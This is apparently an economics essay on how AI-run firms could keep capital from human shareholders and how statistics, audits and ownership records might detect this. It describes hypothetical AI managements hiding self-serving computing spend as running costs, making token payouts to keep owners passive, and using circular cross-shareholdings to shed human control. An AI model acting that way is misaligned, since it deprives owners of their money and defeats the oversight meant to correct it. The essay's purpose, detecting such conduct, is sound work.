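A firm without an owner has to get its first capital from someone, and few people would give away a profitable business. But if the firm survived, its capital could grow large, and nobody would ever have the right to vote for a dividend. At a return of 10 percent a year with nothing paid out, $1 million becomes almost $14 billion in a century.

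### Money spent before it becomes profit

Shareholders' protections over dividends all apply to profit, so an AI management could avoid them by leaving no profit. The example firm from the first section has an operating surplus of 40. If its AI manager buys computing time worth 30 for the AI's own projects and records this as a running cost, the surplus falls to 10. After paying interest, the firm has too little left to replace its worn-out machines, let alone pay a dividend. Its shareholders may conclude that business is bad. In the national accounts, most of the missing money would not be counted as corporate saving.

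Auditors know what to look for when human executives spend company money on themselves, such as a private jet or a villa. An AI system would probably want computing power, electricity and data, which the business also needs, so auditors would find it harder to tell when the system was spending for its own benefit.

In a comment on Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader suggests that machines would have many ways to make consumption, trade, employment and capital spending hard to tell apart. Davidson, a critic of the disempowerment argument, agrees that this could shift the economy towards AI systems' goals and help them avoid tax, even if nobody pays them wages.

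Company law forbids managers to divert a firm's money to themselves, and shareholders can sue to get it back. These cases usually depend on who gained. An AI manager has no house or bank account for a court to examine, and it may have spent the money on computing time from an ordinary supplier at the market price. The shareholders would have to show that the computing time served no business purpose, which again is hard to check.

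Catalini and colleagues model this loss for the economy as a whole. They define the activity that absorbs resources without serving people as:

> Resource leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of AI work that people can verify) × amount of AI work

Alignment here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems follow what people want. If there are 100 units of AI work, alignment is 0.9 and people can verify 60 percent of the work, the leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. If alignment falls to 0.8 and the verifiable share falls to 30 percent, the leak rises to 14. There is no leak if alignment is perfect or people can verify all the work.

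The model then subtracts the leak from what the economy can add to its capital:

> Growth of capital = output − human consumption − resource leak − depreciation

With output of 100, consumption of 70 and depreciation of 14, a leak of 4 leaves 12 for new capital, while a leak of 14 leaves only 2. Measured GDP can still boom, because the AI systems are producing and trading a great deal. Their output looks useful and passes automated tests but fails to do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues give the early example of Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm consistently overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

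These equations show how a leak would compete with consumption and investment, but not how large it is or will be. Subtracting AI work from output assumes that each unit of misdirected work reduces output by exactly one unit, which nobody has measured. The leak in this model uses up resources and leaves the economy with less capital, so the model fits an AI management that wastes or consumes the firm's money better than one that builds ever more factories and data centres.

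Whether the leak is a loss depends on how much society values the AI systems' own activity, a value judgement that Catalini and colleagues include as a parameter. If it is zero, the systems are tools and everything they absorb for themselves is waste, whereas if it is one, they are humanity's successors and what they use counts as much as human consumption.

### Whether owning the capital protects people

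Davidson argues that people will remain economically powerful even if their labour becomes worthless, because they will own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly produce more computing power. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and give the money to people.

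Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own capital. A person can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible on her behalf and never interfere. She then competes as effectively as anyone and still owns the proceeds. For companies made up only of AI systems, he would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the systems could be trusted.

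The opposing case rests partly on a comparison with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Much of the new wealth went to people who built factories and railways, and the aristocracy's share of the economy shrank, though many aristocrats stayed rich. If AI also creates new kinds of capital, today's owners may miss most of the growth too.

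Even if AI systems keep only a little of what they produce, the share of capital that people control could shrink substantially over time. Suppose it shrinks by 1 percent each year. After 69 years, it would be half what it was. If total capital grows by 10 percent a year, people would still have about 360 times as much capital as they started with, so they could be extraordinarily rich while controlling less of the economy every year.

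The leak can build up, however, only if AI systems can hold capital outside the control of human owners. If every firm has human shareholders who can make it pay out, the capital an AI manager accumulates still belongs to the shareholders. The arithmetic applies to firms that nobody owns or whose owners have lost control, so it cannot show how common such firms would become.

One of the people who first set out the disempowerment argument replies to Davidson that a claim to income can lose its meaning. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Another reader objects that the English monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that formal ownership and control can separate, but it is less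 useful for predicting whether owners would let this happen without resisting.

Davidson argues that competition would push AI wages down towards running costs. A reader points out that if competition always pushed income down to running costs, no company could grow. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepts that AI wages would probably not fall quite that far, but he expects them to come close.

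He also concedes that the income from capital would go to a small part of humanity. He thinks all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AI. He says this is a guess after spending a couple of days on the question.

The argument from ownership is convincing for shareholders whose AI managers work in their interest, and for those who can still insist on being paid. It is much weaker for people who own no shares. They also depend more on the state, because in an economy without wages, someone who lost her savings could not support herself by going back to work, as she can today.

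### AI-run businesses so far

The businesses that AI systems have openly run are tiny. In the best-known trial, Anthropic let its Claude model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave too many discounts.

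A second phase later that year used newer models, added shops in New York and London, and mostly made money. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the early losses are weak evidence of what these systems could do now.

In a trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI system decided what to buy and what to charge, but it had no legal claim to the revenue, and the two companies could end the trial whenever they liked. Large companies use AI on a far greater scale, but their human boards still decide on dividends and buybacks.

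## What corporate saving data could reveal about AI-run firms

If an AI running a company stopped paying the human shareholders, corporate saving could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what the AI did with the money.

### One firm under AI management

The example firm from the first section has gross value added of 100, saves 20, invests 18 and pays dividends of 10. Suppose an AI management takes over and the human shareholders receive nothing more. The table is an invented illustration that keeps taxes at 7 and interest at 3 to show each change separately.

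| Use of the money | Gross saving | Investment | Net lending | Recorded payout | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 to human shareholders, as before | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Buys computers for 10 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 | Rises if investors expect later payouts, otherwise falls |
| Rents computing for 10 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | Falls, because profit is lower |
| Buys bonds for 10 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 | Rises if investors expect later payouts, otherwise falls |
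| Pays its net profit of 16 to a foundation without owners | 14 | 14 | 0 | 16 | No market price if the foundation holds every share |

Computers that the firm buys count as investment, so the cancelled dividend appears as extra saving. But computers wear out quickly. Once the firm spends 10 a year replacing old ones, its depreciation is also 10 higher, and its net saving is back at 6. Gross saving is measured before depreciation, so it is the better measure for finding this kind of firm.

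If the firm rents the same computing, the rent is a running cost, like electricity, so gross value added falls to 90 and profit falls with it. Saving stays at 20, the same as when the firm paid its shareholders the dividend.

Part of the missing 10 is counted as saving at the company that owns the computers. If that company spends 3 on power and staff and keeps 7 to replace its machines, the two firms together save 27. A statistician looking at the whole sector would see some extra saving, but it would be at an ordinary cloud provider with human shareholders. If the provider is abroad, the domestic accounts include none of its saving.

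The firm that belongs to a foundation without owners pays out all its net profit and has the lowest saving in the table. Economists usually count non-profit bodies together with households, so the statistics might even record the 16 it pays out as household income.

The table lists the four ways AI-run firms could keep capital from people, only some of which raise corporate saving. The row where the firm buys computers would look the same if human directors had cancelled the dividend to expand the business for its owners.

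### How large AI-run firms would have to be

Even firms that do save more would be hard to see in national totals. The change they cause in the corporate saving rate is:

> Change = AI-run firms' share of value added × (their saving rate − other firms' saving rate)

Suppose AI-run firms save 60 percent of their value added and other firms save 20 percent. The example firm would reach 60 percent if it replaced half its staff with its own computers and paid no dividends. Its wages would fall from 60 to 30, leaving 60 to save after taxes and interest. The gap between the two rates is 40 points, so the national rate rises by 0.4 points for each percent of value added that AI-run firms produce. To raise it by 2 points, they would have to produce 5 percent of value added.

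American corporations produced $17.9 trillion of value added in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross value added of corporate business*, and 5 percent of that is about $895 billion.

The required share is larger if AI-run firms rent their computing. If the example firm cut half its staff and spent 30 a year renting computing, it would save 30 out of a value added of 70, or 43 percent. Such firms would need to produce almost 9 percent of corporate value added to raise the national rate by 2 points.

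Ordinary changes in the saving rate are big enough to hide an increase of this size. Dividing FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Gross Saving Including Foreign Earnings Retained Abroad* by its *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Gross Value Added, Transactions* gives the saving rate of American non-financial companies for each year from 1980 to 2024.

| Year | Saving rate |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 16.5% |
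| 1990 | 15.6% |
| 2000 | 16.5% |
| 2008 | 19.5% |
| 2010 | 23.5% |
| 2017 | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2024 | 19.9% |

The standard deviation of the yearly changes is about 1 point. The rate moved by 2 points or more in three of the 44 years, and it rose by 4 points between 2008 and 2010, when no AI system was running a company. At the assumed saving rates, AI-run firms would have had to produce a tenth of corporate value added to cause a 4-point rise.

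Taxes and refunds can cause equally large movements. The 2-point rise in 2018 was mostly a recovery from the last quarter of 2017, when saving dropped from $521 billion to $307 billion, probably because of the one-time tax on profits held abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, FRED data show that gross saving rose 18 percent from the previous quarter, while the same companies' adjusted undistributed profits fell 8 percent. Companies received about $140 billion in refunds that quarter, roughly 3.5 percent of a quarter's value added. That is larger than the signal from AI-run firms if they made up a twentieth of the economy.

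Waiting for a trend helps less than one might expect. Suppose AI-run firms gain 1 percentage point of corporate value added every year, which adds 0.4 points a year to the saving rate. If ordinary yearly changes are independent of one another, their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time. After 4 years the AI-run firms have added 1.6 points, but the ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 2. The signal reaches two standard deviations, a common test for a real effect, only after 25 years:

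> 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, and 2 × √25 = 10 points

By then, AI-run firms would produce a quarter of corporate value added. The estimate is rough because yearly changes in saving are not fully independent, but it suggests that a warning based on the national saving rate would come decades too late.

Looking at single companies removes most of this noise, but a high saving rate would still prove little. In the figures from Chen and colleagues, Apple's saving rate was nearly as high as the assumed 60 percent, yet its directors were human and later returned a great deal of money to shareholders.

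### Fast growth and small payouts

A loyal management may also have good reason to pay out very little. Suppose a firm's capital earns a net profit of r percent a year, and the firm grows by g percent a year without borrowing or selling shares. With capital of K, its profit is rK and it needs gK for expansion. It can pay out the rest:

> Payout ÷ net profit = (rK − gK) ÷ rK = 1 − g/r

| Return on capital (r) | Growth (g) | Share of profit paid out |
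|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 70% |
| 10% | 8% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 75% |

A firm that earns 20 percent a year on its capital and uses its profit to grow by 18 percent pays out only the remaining tenth of that profit, even if its managers care only about the shareholders. The shareholders should be pleased, because if they could earn 10 percent elsewhere, each dollar the firm reinvests at 20 percent is worth about $2 to them.

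This firm's payments do not stay small, despite its low payout ratio. A firm that also starts with capital of 100 but earns 10 percent and grows by 3 percent would at first pay its owners 7 a year, while this firm would pay 2. The fast-growing firm would be paying more within ten years, and after thirty years it would pay 287 a year against the slower firm's 17.

If AI makes firms more profitable and lets them grow faster, payout ratios could fall across the economy without any loss of human control. The five technology companies that spent more than their operating cash flow in 2026 would have set off such a false alarm, because human boards had decided to build the data centres.

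The formula also cannot detect a management that expands only for its own sake, because it takes the firm's growth as given, whether or not the owners wanted it. If a firm reinvests all its earnings at a 10 percent return, it grows by 10 percent, and the formula then predicts a payout of zero, which matches what shareholders receive.

No waiting period fully solves this, because a firm that will pay out later has the same accounts as one that never will until the payouts start. An observer can only set a deadline for payouts to start, and a loyal firm with an unusually long project would miss it.

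A slowdown in growth is more informative than the passage of time. Suppose the firm still earns 20 percent, but its growth drops from 18 to 5 percent because it has run out of customers to win. Expansion now takes only a quarter of the profit, so a loyal management can pay out the other 75 percent. If the payout stays at 10 percent, the firm is keeping 65 percent of its profit for something other than growth. The money may be in bonds, or management may have spent it on assets that don't count as capital.

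Human managers raise dividends slowly when profits grow, so a few years of low payouts after a firm's growth slows would be weak evidence of AI control. Japanese companies kept large sums for decades after their growth had slowed, so even a long delay in raising payouts would justify investigation but not prove AI control.

### Whether firms return more than they take in

A better test than the saving rate would compare what investors put into companies with what they get back. *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) presents such a test for whole economies. It is meant to show whether a country is dynamically inefficient, meaning that it has accumulated so much capital that everyone would be better off with less.

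Their measure is the net flow of goods from firms to investors:

> Net flow = profit − investment = consumption − labour income

Profit here is before interest, taxes and depreciation. The net flow to investors includes share buybacks and subtracts new share issues. Abel and colleagues ask whether the capital sector is "on net a spout or a sink". The economy is efficient if this flow is always positive, by at least some fixed fraction of the value of capital, and has too much capital if the flow is always negative by such a fraction.

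An example shows why it is wasteful for the capital sector to permanently take in more than it yields. Suppose machines last one year, each 100 invested yields 102 the next year, and investment grows by 5 percent a year. If people invest 100 in the first year, the capital sector yields 102 in the second year and takes in 105. If they instead consume 1 more in the first year and invest 99, the second year's output is 1.02 lower, but they can keep their consumption unchanged by investing 1.02 less.

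That cut is 0.97 percent of the second year's investment, down from 1 percent the year before. In the third year the cut is 0.94 percent, and the share keeps shrinking. Somebody has consumed more without anyone ever having to consume less. If each 100 had yielded 108 instead, the cuts would have grown faster than investment until some later generation had to consume less.

Abel and colleagues found that the United States passed the test easily. Profit exceeded investment by more than 8 percent of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) every year from 1929 to 1985. In 1985, profit was 28.0 percent of GNP and investment was 16.5 percent, so the capital sector supplied a net 11.5 percent of GNP. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan also passed every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested much more than the United States, but its profits were also higher.

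The economists did not apply the test to AI-run firms, but a statistician could do so by adding up the profits of all such firms and subtracting their investment. For the example firm, the result is 40 − 18 = 22. If the AI management cancels the dividend of 10 and buys computers instead, the result is 40 − 28 = 12. Shareholders then receive nothing, but the firm still counts as a spout because its taxes of 7, interest of 3 and net lending of 2 all count as money flowing out.

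An AI-run firm could therefore pass this test while building up great wealth. Suppose it invests 18, pays no dividend, and lends the remaining 12 to households by buying their mortgages. The loans let households buy more goods this year, so the firm doesn't reduce consumption. But households now owe it 12 more, and their future interest payments will go to a firm that no person controls. The test tracks only goods, so it doesn't measure the financial claims that determine who ends up owning the capital.

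Young firms can cause the opposite error. Abel and colleagues point out that if people regularly start new firms by selling shares, the total flow from firms to investors can be negative even when every established firm pays dividends. A new group of AI-run firms would probably look like a sink for output in its first years, whoever eventually benefited.

### Profits that do not come from investment

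Monopoly profits and land rents can also make capital look more productive than it is. Suppose firms earn 40 and invest 30, so they appear to return 10. If 15 of the 40 comes from monopoly pricing, the capital earned only 25, which is 5 less than the firms invested. Abel and colleagues recognised both problems but doubted that they were large enough to change the result for the United States. They argued that if monopoly profits had been large, investors would have valued firms far above the cost of their assets, and for most of the previous fifty years they had not.

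Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, repeated the calculation with newer data and larger corrections. He removed land rents, because investment doesn't create land. He also removed two thirds of mixed income, the earnings of businesses such as law practices and farms, because he treated that share as pay for the owners' work.

The corrections matter most for Japan. The earlier study's allowance for land rents, about 5 percent of national income, was based on American data. Geerolf puts them at around 17 percent of GDP in Japan, where land is much scarcer. After the corrections, investment in Japan and South Korea exceeded capital income in every year he could measure. None of the 16 countries he studied passed the test for efficiency, but most did not clearly fail it either, because investment was above capital income in some years and below it in others. In an unfinished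 draft of the study from 2019, Geerolf goes further and claims that the return on extra capital is far below the growth rate everywhere.

These results depend on estimates that are hard to check. Nobody observes land rents directly, so Geerolf assumes that land earns a share of capital income equal to its share of assets. He also warns that South Korea may still have been building up its capital, in which case heavy investment would be normal.

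If he is right, some human-run economies have been sinks for decades. A group of AI-run firms that took in more than it returned would not stand out from Japanese companies in general. One would have to compare the group with human-run firms of similar age in the same industries.

It is not clear that monopoly profits should be subtracted when the question is human ownership. If an AI-run firm charges high prices and pays the profit to its shareholders, the money still reaches people, though at customers' expense. The figure without monopoly profits is the right one for judging whether the firm invests too much, but the figure that includes them is closer to what its owners could receive.

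Even with perfect data, the test could not give a final answer, because efficiency depends on the economy's whole future path and the data cover only a limited number of years. Abel and colleagues accept this, and could conclude only that the economy would prove efficient if it continued to behave as it had.

### Payments that reach people

A more direct approach is to count the money that people receive. For AI-run firms as a group:

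> Net payout to people = dividends + buybacks + cash takeovers − new shares sold, counting only payments to and from people

Payments through pension funds and mutual funds would count, since these funds hold the money for particular people, but payments to another AI-run firm or to a foundation without beneficiaries would not. In the table of cases, this measure is 10 for the firm that pays its human shareholders and zero for all the others. Unlike corporate saving, it is the same whether a firm rents or buys its computers.

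Like any measure of payouts, this one would be misleading for fast-growing firms. A firm that is still expanding may have good reasons to pay people nothing, and one that has just sold shares to the public would show a negative figure. Comparing the payout with 1 − g/r helps with firms that grow slowly.

The measure can also look healthy while people are losing their claim on capital. If an AI-run firm buys other companies for cash, the sale looks like a large payout to their human owners, but they have given up their claim on later profits. Payouts from selling a stake therefore need to be reported separately from dividends, which leave the owners' stake intact.

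The measure also leaves out wages, taxes and lower prices. An AI-run firm that paid half its profit in tax might do more for people without shares than one that paid large dividends to a few rich families.

### Market value and the money firms keep

Share prices reflect what investors expect to receive in the future, which accounts do not show. If a firm keeps 100 of profit over ten years and its market value rises by 100 more than that of similar firms, investors apparently expect the money to reach them in some form. If its value rises by only 20 more, they apparently expect to lose most of it. This comparison could distinguish a firm that will pay later from one that never will, because a share certain never to pay its holder should be worth nothing.

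But even for human-run companies, economists disagree about the result. Geerolf quotes work by Fama and French on American companies from 1951 to 2000. If the average stock return measures what investors required, companies earned less on their investment than their cost of capital, so keeping profits destroyed value. If investors expected the lower returns implied by the growth of dividends and earnings, the same investment was profitable. Because the result depends on this assumption even with fifty years of data from many companies, the test is a weak basis for accusing a particular AI management.

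As with any company, a bubble, falling interest rates, market power or uncounted software could hide that an AI-run firm was wasting its profits. Bad news about the whole industry could make a well-run firm look wasteful.

AI-run firms could also distort share prices. Suppose ten of them use their retained profits to buy one another's shares. Their purchases support the share prices, and a human who sells gets a good price, but the firms may never pay a dividend to any person. Investors would then be trusting a price that depends on the firms' own spending. Private firms and firms owned by foundations have no share price, so the test would miss the ownerless companies that matter most.

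### Tracing ownership to people

One could instead ask who owns each firm, and follow the shares through holding companies and funds until they reach a person. Suppose people own 40 percent of an AI-run firm directly, and a holding company owns the other 60 percent. People own half of the holding company, and a foundation without owners has the other half. People's share of the firm is:

> 40 + (60 × 0.5) = 70 percent

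This would find the firm in the table that pays its profit to a foundation, and every measure of saving misses it. It also works at any growth rate, because a firm has an owner even if it pays nothing out.

Circular ownership can make the result meaningless. Take ten identical companies in which people own 1 percent of the shares and the other nine companies own 99 percent. If h is the share that ultimately belongs to people, then:

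> h = 0.01 + 0.99h, so h = 1

As with the Japanese cross-shareholdings, people own everything on paper but have too few votes to make any of the companies pay out. If people sell their last shares, the equation becomes h = h, which any number satisfies, and the ten companies have no human owner. A difference of a tenth of a percent in people's shareholdings could therefore determine whether a register showed full human ownership or none.

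A useful ownership record would therefore show votes as well as shares of profit. It would still not show whether owners with full legal rights are able to judge or replace the AI management. It could also be wrong if someone lets a firm list her as an owner when she has no real connection to it.

### Ghost GDP

Another proposal compares the growth of output with the growth of income. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, calls the difference "Ghost GDP". This is Xupeng Chen of New York University, not the Chen who studied corporate saving. He is concerned that AI could replace well-paid workers so quickly that consumers can't afford what the economy produces. He defines the gap as:

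> Ghost GDP = growth of real output − growth of total labour income

If output grows by 5 percent and labour income by 2 percent, Ghost GDP is 3 percentage points. This definition fits Chen's question about workers' spending, but it treats all profit as if no person received it. Chen's chart of American data uses personal income instead of labour income, which makes a large difference.

Households initially receive 73 from the example firm in wages, interest and dividends. Suppose the firm's value added then grows from 100 to 110 while wages stay at 60, and the extra 10 goes to one of three uses.

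| Use of the extra 10 | Ghost GDP with labour income | Ghost GDP with personal income |
|---|---|---|
| Higher dividends | 10 | −3.7 |
| Share buybacks | 10 | 10 |
| Kept by the firm | 10 | 10 |

When the gap is measured using labour income, it is 10 points even if people receive all the extra money. When it is measured using personal income, it disappears if the firm pays a dividend but remains if the firm buys back shares, because money from selling shares does not count as income. Neither measure shows whether a firm that keeps its profit has human owners.

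Government payments also affect the version of Ghost GDP that uses personal income. If the state taxes the firm's extra profit and gives the money to households, Ghost GDP falls. That is right for a measure of what people can spend, but it hides the change in who controls production.

If AI makes goods 10 percent cheaper and dollar wages stay the same, workers can buy about 11 percent more. Chen acknowledges this competing effect but expects it to be weaker where companies keep the savings as profit, where people spend most of their money on services such as housing and health care, and where they have fixed debts to repay.

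He also expects money to change hands less often as labour income shrinks, because workers spend more of each dollar than owners of capital do. In his model, the speed at which money circulates (GDP divided by the money supply) is proportional to:

> 0.85 × labour share + 0.15 × (1 − labour share) + government transfers

If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent and transfers are zero, circulation slows by 13 percent, assuming spending of 15 cents per dollar of capital income. This estimate is probably too high, since Chen notes that studies put that spending at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, circulation slows by 8 percent.

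The velocity of money fell by 36 percent between 1997 and 2025. Most of that fall came before companies used AI on any scale, so treating it as a sign of AI-run firms would have led to a false alarm long before any existed. Central banks were also expanding the money supply for much of the period, which lowers velocity whatever happens to wages.

Chen says what would count against his predictions. The prediction about money fails if money circulates at the same speed or faster while GDP grows. The prediction about prices fails if the prices of goods in industries that use AI fall faster than wages there. He presents the study as a stress test, not a forecast. In the typical run of his simulations, new kinds of work absorb the workers whom AI replaces, but about 14 percent of runs end with demand down by more than 30 percent.

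Ghost GDP is most useful for noticing that wages and household income have fallen behind output. It cannot be used to identify the firms responsible or to tell whether people still own them.

### A way to monitor AI-run firms

All of these measures work better if one knows which firms are run by AI systems. The scheme below is a proposal, and its thresholds are judgements. A statistical agency would have to test them on past data before relying on them.

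An agency could start by adding questions to its existing business surveys. It would ask every company with a value added above, say, $50 million what share of its spending AI systems proposed, how often people rejected or changed those proposals, and whether shareholders could replace the management within a month. The agency would list a company as AI-run if AI systems proposed more than half of its spending and people changed less than 1 percent of the proposals. Being listed would not imply that anything was wrong, since some human boards approve nearly everything because the proposals are good.

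The agency could then link the list to tax returns, company accounts and ownership registers, and calculate five measures.

| Measure | Frequency | Threshold for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run firms' share of corporate value added | Every quarter | 1 percent |
| Votes that trace back to people | Every year, and whenever control changes | Below 50 percent |
| Net payout to people over five years, for firms growing by less than 5 percent a year | Every year | Less than half of 1 − g/r |
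| Extra yearly profit for each dollar kept over five years | Every year | Less than half the return investors require |
| Spending on computing, bought and rented, relative to sales | Every quarter | Twice the median of the industry |

The first threshold, 1 percent of American corporate value added, is deliberately low. At the 2025 level of output, that is about $179 billion. Under the earlier assumptions, firms producing that much would raise the saving rate by at most 0.4 points, less than half of a typical yearly change, so they would show up on the list well before they were visible in the national accounts. Crossing the threshold would be a reason to expand the survey to smaller companies.

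The payout threshold applies only to slow-growing firms because a low payout is most informative in their case. If such a firm earns 10 percent on its capital and grows by 3 percent, it could pay out 70 percent of its profit. The agency would look more closely if people received less than 35 percent of the profit.

The fourth measure is meant to identify firms that expand without benefiting their owners. If a firm retains 100 in profit over five years and its yearly profit rises by only 3, it has earned 3 percent on the money, when investors might require 10 percent. A recession could produce the same result, so the agency should compare each firm with human-run firms in the same industry over the same years.

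Spending on computing is the only measure in the table aimed at money that is spent before it can become profit. It has to include computing rented from foreign suppliers, or a firm could drop below the threshold by moving its contracts abroad. Firms that have simply replaced more of their staff with AI would also exceed the threshold. The agency could look at these firms' wages and computing costs together, since a firm that saves 30 on wages and spends 30 more on computing has not become more expensive to run.

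Most of the firms that exceed a threshold will probably be harmless. Suppose the list contains 10,000 firms, of which 100 are keeping capital from their owners. If the measures detect 80 of these and wrongly pick out 5 percent of the others, the agency has 575 firms to examine, and only 80, or 14 percent, are keeping capital from their owners. Publishing the firms' names at this stage would be unfair. Requiring a firm to exceed two thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

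For each firm it selects, the agency would need evidence that statistics cannot provide:

- **Ownership:** Investigators would follow the votes through every holding company and foundation, and ask the people at the end of the chain whether they know what they own and have ever used their rights.
- **Computing:** Auditors would compare the firm's bills with logs of what the computers did, and ask an independent engineer to estimate how much computing the business needs. They would pay most attention to work that nobody in the business had requested.
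- **Control:** Shareholders would instruct the management to make a payment that it had not planned, for example 5 percent of the year's profit within thirty days. They could also replace the AI system for a week and see whether the firm still followed its owners' instructions.

Owners can test directly whether they can get their money from an AI-run firm by asking for a payment it hadn't planned. Neither a saving rate nor a share price can test this directly. The firm might have a good reason for refusing, such as a loan agreement that forbids dividends, but an outsider can check whether that reason is real.

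An AI management could also pass the test by promptly paying a small amount so that its owners leave the rest of the capital alone. Shareholders should vary the size and timing of their demands for cash, and occasionally ask for enough to make the management give up a project it wants. If the firm is worth more with the project, this costs the owners money. At a return of 20 percent, withdrawing 10 from a project gives up 2 a year. The owners would have to weigh that loss against the value of learning whether they could withdraw the money at all.
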